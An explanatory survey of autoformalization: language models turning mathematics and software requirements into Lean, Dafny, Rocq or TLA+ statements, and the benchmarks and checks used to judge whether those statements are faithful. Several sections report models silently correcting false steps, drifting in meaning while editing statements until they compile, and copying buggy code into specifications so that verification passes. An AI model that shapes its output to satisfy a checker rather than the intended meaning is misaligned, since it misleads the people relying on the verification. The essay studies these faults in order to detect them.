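Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. To formalize this statement, a current pipeline such as that of *MathForm* (2026) would first have a language model plan what to look up in Lean's library, Mathlib. Without the retrieved definitions, models tend to use plausible names that don't exist. Stating Fermat's theorem requires little more than the natural numbers, but Mathlib may lack the definitions needed in other areas. For *MathAdv* (2026), a collection of test problems for theorem provers, researchers could not state some problems in Riemannian geometry. *Beyond the Library* (2026) deals with such gaps by having one agent list the missing concepts, which the pipeline then defines one by one before stating the theorem.

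Next, the model writes a candidate statement, under instructions not to attempt a proof. Suppose it produces this line:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Some pipelines generate several candidate translations and choose among them. *Beyond the Library* ranks them by the share of related lemmas its agents prove, a model's judgement of whether the meaning is right, and the length of the code.

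Lean then compiles the candidate, checking that every name exists and that every expression has a suitable type. *MathAdv* reports that language models are much less reliable than the compiler at determining whether Lean will accept code, so the pipeline has to run the compiler itself. If compilation fails, the model receives its code and the error message and tries again. *M2F* (2026) applies this loop to whole textbooks and papers, translating all the statements before the proofs. It keeps an edit only if Lean's feedback shows an objective improvement.

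The line above compiles, but it doesn't state Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard uses it on Xena as an example of a misstatement. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Adding the conditions that a, b and c are not 0 fixes it. To catch such mistakes, many pipelines have a language model translate the formal statement back into English and compare the result with the original. *MathForm* returns any discrepancy to the generator along with the compiler's messages. The compiler checks types reliably, but the check on meaning depends on a model's judgment, so the *MathAdv* team had human experts review every statement at the end.

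### Training pairs from formal text

A model learns to translate by training on pairs of texts with the same meaning, but few texts exist in both English and Lean. Researchers therefore create pairs by taking statements from a formal library and having a language model describe them in English. They then train a translator with the English as input and the formal statement as output.

Translating formal statements into English is easier than the reverse because the formal statement contains everything needed to write the English one, whereas English often leaves out assumptions (Weng, Du and colleagues, 2025, *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models*). Herald, a dataset made this way from Mathlib, has about 580,000 statements and 44,000 proofs. The formal half of each pair has already compiled, so any mistake is likely to be in the English half. But the pairs cover only mathematics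 that somebody has already formalized, and the generated English is probably more explicit than what people write.

### From competition problems to whole theories

The first evidence that general language models could do this came from Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*. They gave Google's PaLM and OpenAI's Codex, a model for writing code, competition problems in English with a request to translate them for Isabelle. One problem was to prove that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Codex wrote:

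```
theorem
  fixes f :: "nat ⇒ nat"
  assumes "∀ n. f (f n) = n + 1987"
  shows False
```

This translation is correct because it states that a contradiction follows if such a function exists, and because Isabelle's `nat` includes 0, as the problem requires. But Codex translated only 25.3 per cent of 150 problem statements perfectly, and the task did not include proofs.

Four years later, models were translating some of the longest proofs in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents worked from a published, simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof. They proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. The agents failed at first because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a graph of the dependencies between theorems so that each agent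 could see what to prove next. It also stored an English description of every statement, so agents could search for existing results instead of proving them again. The only human mathematical input was occasional instructions about priorities.

The statement of Fermat's theorem was easy to check because Mathlib already contained one, and the comparator tool confirmed that the two matched. Axiom's formalization of the classification of finite simple groups had no existing statement to compare against. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), engineers and mathematicians directed the AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The team had to resolve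 34 noteworthy problems found in the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Because the published argument was flawed, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves the theorem by a different route.

These projects also built many of the definitions they needed. In April 2026, Min and colleagues wrote that no method attempted to formalize the axioms, definitions and basic lemmas that a theorem depends on. In Euclidean geometry, their example, the best method succeeded on 71.4 per cent of theorem statements, but only after people had formalized those foundations. By October, the statement of Axiom's theorem relied on an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. In November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presented a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry,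 in about 16 million lines that other projects can import.

OpenAI's release of October 2026 was different because the mathematics was new. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the Lean files as formalizations of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but Buzzard found that its Lean file covers only a corollary. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, OpenAI acknowledged that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". By mid-November, three papers had been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code.

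### A withdrawal that must not overdraw the account

A software requirement is usually shorter than a theorem but harder to pin down. Take the sentence "a withdrawal must never overdraw the account". In Dafny, `requires` introduces a precondition, `ensures` introduces a postcondition, and `old(balance)` means the balance before the method ran. A literal translation is:

```
method Withdraw(amount: int)
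  requires amount > 0 && balance >= 0
  ensures  balance >= 0
```

A method that empties the account whatever the amount satisfies this specification, and so does one that never pays out. The specification also has to determine the new balance:

```
method Withdraw(amount: int)
  requires 0 < amount <= balance
  ensures  balance == old(balance) - amount
```

Now the balance can't go below zero, because the precondition limits the amount to what the account contains. But the theorem covers only calls that satisfy the precondition. If a cash machine asks for too much, the specification allows the method to do anything. To cover this case, the method needs to be able to refuse:

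```
method Withdraw(amount: int) returns (ok: bool)
  requires amount > 0 && balance >= 0
  ensures  ok <==> amount <= old(balance)
  ensures  ok ==> balance == old(balance) - amount
  ensures  !ok ==> balance == old(balance)
```

The first postcondition makes the method accept a withdrawal exactly when the account has enough money. Without it, a method that refuses every request would pass. The last one prevents a refused withdrawal from changing the balance. (A complete Dafny program must also state which data the method may change.) The English sentence doesn't cover refusals, so it would also allow the bank to pay out whatever is left or to charge for the refusal, although a charge could overdraw an empty account.

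Fees raise a similar question for successful withdrawals. If the account holds 100 euros and each withdrawal costs 2, a customer can withdraw 100 only if the fee doesn't count or the bank collects it elsewhere. Pending payments matter too. Suppose the bank has approved a card payment of 30 euros but not yet deducted it. A withdrawal of 80 leaves 20 in the account, and the card payment then takes the balance to −10. No withdrawal took the balance below zero, yet the customer is overdrawn. If the bank decides that both should count, the specification becomes:

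```
method Withdraw(amount: int, fee: int, pending: int)
    returns (ok: bool)
  requires amount > 0 && fee >= 0 && 0 <= pending <= balance
  ensures  ok <==> amount + fee <= old(balance) - pending
  ensures  ok ==> balance == old(balance) - amount - fee
  ensures  !ok ==> balance == old(balance)
```

The balance therefore always covers the pending payments after the method runs. If the withdrawal succeeds, the new balance is old(balance) − amount − fee, which the first postcondition requires to be at least `pending`. If it fails, the balance is unchanged, so it is still at least `pending` by the precondition.

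Adding a clause to a withdrawal method's precondition or postcondition is not enough to handle simultaneous withdrawals, because these conditions describe a single run of the method without interference. Suppose two machines each receive a request for 80 euros from an account that holds 100. Both read the balance, find it sufficient, and record a new balance of 20. The machines have paid out 160 euros, but the recorded balance never fell below zero. The specification could require the check and the subtraction to happen as a single indivisible step. Alternatively, the formal model could include every order in which the machines' steps can occur, with an invariant that the recorded balance equals all deposits minus all money paid out.

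Even "overdraw" is ambiguous, since some accounts have an agreed limit below zero. A language model that formalizes the original sentence has to settle all these questions. Unless it asks the bank or explains its choices, the bank gets a precise formula with no sign that the model chose between meanings.

### How well models write program specifications

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write Rocq specifications for HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python exercises. The models saw each exercise's description and a correct program. To test a specification, the researchers inserted the input and output of a test case and had a language model try to prove in Rocq that the output satisfied the specification. Each exercise had about 756 correct test cases on average, plus ten incorrect ones that they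 produced by planting small errors in the program.

The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote 128 specifications that compiled, and 46 of them passed every test, a success rate of 28 per cent across the 164 problems. GPT-5 managed 25 and Claude 4.5 Opus 24. These results depend as much on the prover as on the specifications. On the positive tests, the same prover completed all the proofs for only 50 of the 164 specifications that human experts had written and reviewed, so Gemini's total was close to the experts'. The check for overly weak specifications was also lenient, because a specification failed only if a model could prove that it accepted a wrong answer.

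Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) obtained much higher rates with a different design in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*. They removed the specifications, invariants and hints from 110 Dafny programs and had models restore them from the code, its comments and a few tests. Dafny checks these tests using only the method's specification, not its body. For example, it has to derive from the postcondition alone that searching for 3 in [1, 4, 4, 6] returns −1, meaning "not found". If the postcondition is too weak, the test fails even if the program is correct.

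Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced a version that Dafny accepted for 47 per cent of the programs on the first attempt and for 98.2 per cent within eight attempts. The researchers compared the preconditions and postconditions with those of experts and judged 106 of the 110 equivalent. In three of the others, the precondition left out a restriction stated in the comments, such as that a list must not be empty. In the fourth, the comment asked for any position where a value occurs, but the model's specification required the first. All four specifications were consistent with the code, and adding tests that should fail corrected them.

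Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.5. Alone, it succeeded on 14.6 per cent of the Rocq tasks and, within ten attempts, on 96.4 per cent of the Dafny ones. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in the set-up. Dafny's solver does much of the proving automatically, and its error messages guided up to nine repairs, whereas a Rocq specification needed hundreds of separate proofs to count as a success. Both studies used short exercises and models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how well current models specify large systems.

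### Formal models of code and requirements

A model checker needs a description of states and steps rather than a postcondition. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) had eight open-weight language models, all well behind today's best, translate 400 Python programs into TLA+, a language for such descriptions. They measured how often the model checker ran the result without errors, and what share of the states in a reference TLA+ model also occurred in the generated one. The best results were a runnable translation within three samples for 66.25 per cent of programs and an average state overlap of 49.55 per cent. First rewriting the Python as explicit steps raised the best overlap to 68.54 per cent but reduced the number of runnable translations.

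The overlap is an imperfect measure, since a translation could describe a program correctly with different variables. The task was also easier than translating real software. Chen and colleagues removed programs that used external libraries, with some exceptions, and rewrote features such as classes and recursion, in the end excluding 283 of the original 683 programs. A useful formal model must leave out enough detail for the model checker to finish, but keep enough for the result to apply to the program.

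Another difficulty in building a formal model from written requirements is that a repair can satisfy the verifier by changing what the system does. *Formal Model Construction Guided by Model-Based Proof Sketches* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining value and moves it to the front of the unsorted part. One earlier tool could not prove that this step kept the front of the list sorted, so it added a condition that the smallest value must already be at the front. The model then got stuck on any list that needed sorting. Wang and colleagues organize the model as a tree of cases, so adding a condition to a step also requires specifying what happens when the condition is false. On 27 systems, their method did better than earlier ones at producing models that were valid, provable and correct in behaviour.

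### Why software is harder than mathematics

Mathematicians publish theorems as statements meant to be complete, and Fermat's Last Theorem takes only one line. The requirements for a bank withdrawal are spread across contracts, regulations and staff habits, and some have never been decided. The code is more precise, but it describes what the program does, including its bugs. If a model derives a specification from faulty code, the specification may contain the same fault, and the proof will then succeed even though the code is wrong.

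In mathematics, a proof also provides some evidence that the theorem was stated correctly. Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the classification theorem was stated correctly, because a wrong list of groups would very likely have made the theorem false. A proof that code satisfies a specification provides much less evidence that the specification is right if the specification was derived from that code.

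Mathematicians also share their definitions. Once Mathlib defines a prime number, every later project can reuse the definition, but banks differ in what they mean by an account or a pending payment. Min and colleagues argue that in fields without such a library, building the missing definitions is the main work. They add that in hardware verification, where model checkers handle most of the proving, writing the specification is the bottleneck.

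Finally, software changes. The mathematical formalizations that Min and colleagues list ended after 1.5 to 11 years, but all three software projects, begun in 2005, 2010 and 2012, are still running. When the bank introduces a new fee, the code changes and the old proof may fail. Somebody then has to decide whether the new code is wrong or the specification is out of date.

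## Checking that a formal statement means what was intended

A proof checker takes a formal statement and a proof as input, but not the English text behind the statement. It therefore cannot detect an unfaithful statement, which is one that differs in meaning from its source. Tools that compare a submitted proof with a trusted statement do not remove this problem, because somebody still has to decide whether the trusted statement is right.

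Some unfaithful statements are easy to notice. Over natural numbers that include zero, Fermat's Last Theorem is false, so every attempt to prove it fails and somebody will eventually ask why. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove cause more trouble. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give an example that starts from a real number x for which 3^x = 5. It follows that 3^(x+2) = 9 · 5 = 45. They changed 45 to 51 and gave the false step to Kimina, a language model that its developers had trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Its translation was, in essence:

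```
theorem (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x + 2) = 51
```

This declares x to be a natural number. Since 3^1 = 3 and 3^2 = 9, no natural number satisfies the assumption, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean accepts a proof. For the correct step, with 45, Kimina had declared x to be a real number.

### FaithformBench

Cornish and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a translation that compiles can be unfaithful:

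- Error induction turns a valid step into a false formal statement. The translator Herald, for example, left out the condition that a, b and c are the roots of a particular polynomial. What remained was the claim that abc = 1 implies a³ + b³ + c³ = 3, which fails for 1, −1 and −1.
- Silent correction turns an invalid step into a true formal statement, as Kimina did.
- Semantic drift preserves whether the step is valid but changes its meaning. A translator that wrote 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one would have only this fault.

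A theorem prover can detect error induction and silent correction without a reference translation, provided we already know which steps are valid. Cornish and colleagues took 1,179 solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors, to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad level, and extracted 12,784 steps, each with the earlier steps it depends on. GPT-5.2 then rewrote every step to make it false but still plausible, such as by changing a sign or a bound. On average, three language models judged 97.8 per cent of these changes effective. On a sample of 219, human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's verdict 95.9 per cent of the time.

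Each translator had to formalize both versions of every step. A prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, then tried to prove each translation and its negation. The benchmark's main score is a lower bound on how often a translator is unfaithful:

½ × (share of valid steps refuted) + ½ × (share of invalid steps proved) + (share of all steps without a usable translation)

The first two rates are halved because valid and invalid steps each make up half of the total. A translator with rates of 4, 30 and 10 per cent would score 2 + 15 + 10 = 27 per cent.

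Four of the eight systems were small models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained specifically for translation into Lean. Goedel had the lowest bound of these, followed by StepFun and, some way behind, Kimina and Herald. All four silently corrected many errors. Goedel made the fewest valid steps false and was the only one of the four to fail on less than 10 per cent of inputs from the three harder sources, but it also had the highest rate of silent correction. The other four systems were the general-purpose models Qwen Plus, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, all of which silently corrected fewer errors than the specialized models. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest bounds, lower than Goedel's on every source.

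Cornish and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, since developers train specialized translators towards statements that a prover can prove. Goedel's results fit this explanation. The comparison with general-purpose models is weaker evidence for it, because those models are much larger and their prompt included instructions and examples for formalizing errors exactly as written. Even then, they sometimes produced a provable statement from a false step. Given the false claim that a line segment was 12 units long, GPT-5.2 wrote 12 = 12. When Qwen Plus formalized the false claim that 1/(n² + 5n + 4) equals 1/((n+2)(n+3)), it declared n a natural number. Lean rounds down when dividing natural numbers, so both sides are 0 and the equation holds.

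*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* looked for a related fault on 303 logic problems, where models wrote both the axioms and the proofs. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 produced Lean code that compiled 87 to 99 per cent of the time, and the paper found no evidence of systematic gaming when they wrote axioms and proof together. Silent correction therefore does not occur in every model on every kind of task.

A high score on FaithformBench is strong evidence that a translator is unfaithful, because a weak prover can lower the score by missing failures but cannot raise it. A low score is much weaker evidence that a translator is faithful, since one that writes only 0 = 0 and 0 = 1 would score zero, the best possible result.

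### Statements that compile but are wrong

To detect semantic drift, a person or a model has to compare the formal statement with the original text. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, did this for 227 statements from four university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Their agent combined GPT-5.2 with search tools, a specialized translator and Lean's error messages. It produced translations that compiled for 87.2 per cent of the statements, but only 57.7 per cent of the full set met both criteria. Three people reviewed the 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and the majority found 54 wrong and 13 faithful. An expert found 3 errors in a sample of 70 accepted translations. Based on both reviews, about 61 per cent of the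 agent's translations were probably faithful.

One of the rejected statements was a Lean version of the textbook's claim that a non-empty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The author means invertible matrices, but in Mathlib every matrix has an inverse, which by convention is 0 when no true inverse exists. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every condition in the Lean version but does not contain the identity.

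Compiler feedback, which most translation pipelines rely on, increased the number of such errors. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. With only Lean's error messages, it wrote 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127. Acceptable translations nearly tripled, but statements that compiled and were rejected rose from 9 to 76. A model that keeps editing a statement until it compiles can change its meaning. Among runs with feedback, the judges accepted 82.9 per cent of those that took one or two steps and 11.5 per cent of those that took 19 to 24.

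Newer models do much better. In one attempt without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote statements that compiled 94.3 and 96.0 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83.3 per cent of each model's statements. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejections and classified only 4 as translation errors. When Zhang and colleagues tested this procedure against human labels, it missed about one error in six, and Opus was reviewing some of its own work. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have been trained on them. Still, errors in translating single textbook statements seem to have become far less common.

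This creates a new difficulty for automatic judges, because as translators improve, a larger share of an unchanged judge's rejections are false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 per cent of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of unfaithful ones. If the translator is wrong 30 per cent of the time, 79 per cent of the judge's rejections are real errors. If the translator is wrong 1 per cent of the time, only 8 per cent are.

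### Specifications copied from faulty code

A model writing a program specification often sees the code as well as the requirement, which is a source of error that textbook theorems lack. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a programming-contest problem description and a C program, and asked for a specification in ACSL, a specification language for C. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 gave wrong answers, but the models weren't told which. Verification should fail when a faulty program is checked against a faithful specification.

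For about a quarter of the faulty programs, each model produced a well-formed specification that the researchers' tests classified as faithful. That figure is conservative, because the tests could not classify 303 of the 727 well-formed specifications from GPT-5.5. Across the three models, 185 specifications let a faulty program pass verification, about 7 per cent of all attempts. Of these, 74 were too weak to expose the bug, and the other 111 specified the wrong behaviour as if it were intended because the code had misled the model.

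Measuring success by verification rates rewards this kind of copying. One contest problem is to count the cells at stage n of a shape that starts as a single cell and gains all neighbouring cells at each stage. A correct program returns 2n(n−1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 had only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When it also had the requirement, it defined the count stage by stage, as in the problem, and the verifier could not complete the induction needed to prove that this count equals the formula. The second specification counts as a failure even though it is closer to the requirement. Across all 500 correct programs, 36.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's specifications verified when it had only the code, and 25.2 per cent when it also had the requirement.

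Repair after failed verification has the same weakness. On faulty programs, the share of GPT-5.5's specifications that were faithful peaked after one round of repair and then fell. Wang and colleagues ran all three models without extended reasoning, so these rates may understate what the models can do, but more reasoning would not make a verifier's "pass" any better evidence that a specification matches the requirement.

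### Human review

The most direct remedy is for an expert to read the statement. This catches gross mismatches, such as those in the roughly 38 OpenAI papers whose Lean code does not state the main theorem. It also exposed the problems in a Meta project. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, examined one book for which Meta reported translating 56 per cent of the target statements, and he could not find one without a fatal error.

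Experts also miss errors and disagree with one another. *Ground False* audited 367 formal statements in ProofNet, a benchmark whose Lean versions other researchers had used as correct answers. It found that 28 per cent were false and another 27 per cent were true or undetermined but unfaithful. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on only 70 to 75 per cent of the translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected. The three reviewers gave the statement about matrices 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10. The reviewer who gave it full marks may not have thought of Mathlib's convention for matrices without an inverse.

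The amount of reading can also be prohibitive. Xena mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. A reviewer has to understand all of them to know what the statement means.

### Back-translation

Translating the formal statement back into English, as many pipelines do, also lets people who don't know Lean help review it. But the English can hide the error again. The false version of Fermat's theorem translates back as "for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". A reader who thinks natural numbers start at 1 will find nothing wrong with it.

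*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* compares formal statements instead of English texts. It formalizes a statement, translates the result back into English, formalizes that English version, and uses a solver to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. When they differ, the system diagnoses which translation step was at fault and repairs only that step. In tests on two Texas legal codes, this repaired more than the alternatives did, provided that the diagnosis was reliable. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because if the first translation drops a condition, an accurate back-translation drops it too, and the second formal version will match the first.

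### Agreement between independent translations

A system can translate the same text into a formal statement several times and keep the most common result. This works only if the translations rarely contain the same mistake. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*. The task is to find the largest index at which a list's value is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if no such index exists. Of 30 specifications from one model, 5 were correct, but 8 made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when a valid index exists, so keeping the most common result would have selected an incorrect specification.

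Dai and colleagues try to make shared mistakes less likely by having the model write in two formal languages. They cut sample specifications into fragments and combine these into two small languages made for the task, ensuring that renaming the parts of a formula in one language cannot turn it into a formula in the other. The model translates the text separately into each language, and the system accepts the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best of direct generation, voting and round-trip checking, the method raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0 per cent on one set of programming tasks and 42.9 per cent on another.

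The proof of equivalence is exact, but it shows only that the translations agree with each other. The same model translates the same sentence both times, so if the sentence leaves a detail unspecified and the model habitually fills it in the same way, both translations will contain that detail.

### Tests and mutated programs

Researchers can use concrete examples to test whether a specification matches what people expect. It should accept the expected output for each input and reject wrong outputs. To get realistic wrong outputs, researchers make small changes to a correct program, such as ending a loop one step early, and run the resulting mutants. In the task about the falling list, a mutant that never examines index 1 returns −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], although the right answer is 1. The popular but wrong specification accepts −1 here, and the correct one rejects it.

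Dai and colleagues' accepted specifications that allowed all the expected outputs also rejected 98.6 per cent of mutants on one set of tasks and 96.2 per cent on the other, compared with 92.8 and 78.3 per cent for the strongest alternative. An earlier study that they cite gives an idea of how often model-written specifications are too weak. Of the specifications GPT-5 wrote for short Python exercises, only 39.5 per cent of those that raised no false alarms on the correct program rejected every mutant.

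Tests of a specification, like tests of a program, can miss errors. Mutants are copies of a program with small coding mistakes added, so they are unlikely to reveal that the requirement was misunderstood. The original program must also be correct. If it already contains a bug, a specification copied from it will still reject the mutants and pass the test.

### Entailment checks

A formal statement can also be tested by its consequences. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) have a language model list claims that should follow from the English statement and claims that should not, then use Lean to check which follow from the formal one. In a pilot study of 400 translations, four kinds of error accounted for 94 per cent of the unfaithful ones: reversing the order of "for every" and "there is", omitting an assumption, changing the strength of the conclusion, and changing a type.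 The system writes its test claims to expose these four errors.

On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, the method detected 89.6 per cent of the unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 3.0 per cent of the faithful ones. A language-model judge detected 63.3 per cent of the unfaithful statements. This result may overstate the method's accuracy if the benchmark's errors are mostly of the kinds that the test claims target. The test claims are also written in English first and must be translated, so a misreading can affect both sides of the comparison. Mohammad and Sheikh acknowledge that the method cannot detect a difference in convention that changes none of the tested consequences.

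Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, settle for less than equivalence. Someone who enforces a rule needs a formula that is at least as strict as the intended one, so that nothing forbidden gets through. Someone who relies on a rule that others enforce needs a formula that claims no more than the intended one guarantees. Their example is the requirement "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". A model proposes several formal versions:

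- Both sides present certificates, and the request carries a signed token.
- Both sides present certificates, and the request comes from an approved network address.
- Both sides present certificates.
- The request carries some valid credential.

A solver sorts the candidate formulas by strictness, and the search starts with the strictest and tries to relax them. If formula u is strict enough and v is weaker, then v allows everything u allows plus the cases covered by "v and not u". So v is strict enough exactly when those extra cases also satisfy the requirement. The search uses a language model to check this at each step. If the model never wrongly accepts the extra cases, the chosen formula is safe to enforce, however poor the original list was. Wrongly rejecting them only leaves the formula stricter than necessary.

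On 20 security requirements from Amazon Web Services that experts judged, this method never chose a formula that was too weak. Voting chose one in 25 per cent of cases. Asking the same model about each formula as a whole, without the ordering, also chose one in 25 per cent and rejected every candidate in another 30 per cent. A larger trial of 152 requirements produced at least three formulas that were too weak, and possibly more, because people inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged. An overly strict rule can also be a fault, for instance if it locks out legitimate customers.

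### Contradictory assumptions

A prover can look for one kind of unfaithful statement by trying to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) notes that pipelines for producing training data already use such checks as filters. The check would catch Kimina's theorem, since no natural number x satisfies 3^x = 5. The prover may miss a contradiction, so a better test is to find values that satisfy all the assumptions together.

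Neither test helps with GPT-5.2's 12 = 12, which has no assumptions, or with the statement about matrices, whose assumptions hold for the set containing only zero. A search for a counterexample would reveal the mistake in the matrix statement. A true statement with consistent assumptions can still be the wrong one, and only comparing it with the source will reveal that.

### Is ambiguity harder than any computation?

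Bastounis and colleagues argue that no automatic method can solve this problem in general. They begin with an example in which they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a written argument into Lean. The argument was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, but it relied on an incorrect factorization, (x−1)(x+1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct one, (x−1)²(x+1). Lean therefore verified the theorem but not the written argument.

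Bastounis and colleagues show that the same thing happened in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI's paper and its Lean files both prove that solutions can break down in finite time. But one lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of the input, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. For a bound involving pressure, both the formula and the method of proof differ. Bastounis and colleagues object that the Lean files don't verify the paper's own chain of lemmas, so a reader can't rely on an individual lemma just because the final theorem passed the checker. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and the Lean theorems are still proved. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about the passages containing these mismatches, it described each one within four minutes, so models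 can help to find such differences as well as introduce them.

Their theoretical argument uses a definition of a number that may not exist. Suppose a textbook takes a polynomial p from an infinite list of polynomials with integer coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n+1) and states that (r+1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if such an n exists. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, for example, the equation has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so no such n exists and r is undefined.

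Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must refuse to translate in such a case, so it would have to determine whether n exists. For a single n, a computer can search for a solution, and the search stops if and only if there is one. A device that decides whether any given program stops could therefore settle each n in turn, but if every n has a solution, the checking would never end. Bastounis and colleagues build on the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a method to decide whether such equations have solutions. They show that when k is at least 9, no procedure works, even with that device. They also prove the stronger result that resolving ambiguities in general lies beyond every finite level of a standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems.

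Lean can accept a formal statement that does not mean what was intended. A translator can define n with a Lean function that returns the smallest element of a set, or 0 if the set is empty. In the example, the set is empty, so n becomes 0 and r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the identity for a number that the textbook never defined.

The weak point of the argument is its requirement that the translator refuse. A translator could instead write "there is a smallest n for which the equation has no solution, and the identity holds for the resulting r". That statement is true if n exists and false if it doesn't, and the translator can write it without knowing which. This meets the standard of Cornish and colleagues, under which a faithful translation of an invalid step is false. The uncomputable part is then proving the statement, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can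 do that for every statement. Whether the theorem of Bastounis and colleagues limits translation itself therefore depends on whether a text that refers to something non-existent can have a faithful translation.

*From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) accepts the result but draws the narrower conclusion that no program can always choose the right reading of a sentence, although a program can always list the possible readings.

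### Asking the user

For most software requirements, no program has to make that choice alone. The original sentence leaves open whether a withdrawal fee counts towards an overdraft, so no amount of computation could find the answer there, but the bank can decide in a minute. The theorem of Bastounis and colleagues concerns a translator that must get every text right without help. Like Rice's theorem, it limits what one procedure can do for all cases, but tools can still handle particular cases, ask questions or decline to answer.

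In practice, it is hard to know when to ask for clarification. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* includes a test of whether an evaluator recognizes that a source can be read in more than one way, which is a separate skill from judging whether a translation is right. Disagreement between translations is one sign of ambiguity. In a case study, Dai and colleagues found that a mismatch between their two languages exposed an ambiguity in the task description.

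Acar and Goldweber can turn the disagreement into a specific question. Suppose the payment service must have two independent layers of authentication. Certificates plus either a token or an approved address are enough. The opposite search, for the strictest rule that the requirement certainly implies, yields certificates alone. Systems that combine certificates with some other kind of protection fall between the two results. The user can then say whether the second layer must be a token or an approved address, or whether any independent layer will do. If the service must also meet a payment-card standard that requires proof of authorization for each payment, both searches yield certificates plus a token, and no question is needed.

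When candidate translations of a requirement disagree, it is easier for people to say which one they intended if they are given a concrete case. A bank employee who cannot read Dafny can still say what should happen if an account holds 100 euros and the customer tries to withdraw 150. But the employee's answer may conflict with a regulation, and a large system could raise thousands of such questions. If every candidate translation makes the same unstated assumption, they won't disagree about it, so nobody will be asked whether it is correct.

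## Language models that write proofs of programs

Once people agree on a specification, someone has to prove that the code satisfies it, which used to take most of the time and money. Language models now write many of these proofs. They often make mistakes, but a separate program checks the proofs, so these mistakes don't make the finished proofs unreliable.

### The propose-and-check loop

A language model reads a program and its specification, then proposes what the verifier lacks, such as an invariant, a lemma (an auxiliary theorem) or a whole proof. The verifier accepts or rejects the proposal. If the verifier rejects it, the model receives the error message in its next prompt and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (Kamath, 2024) calls this method guess-and-check.

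The following program squares n by adding up odd numbers:

```
{ n ≥ 0 }
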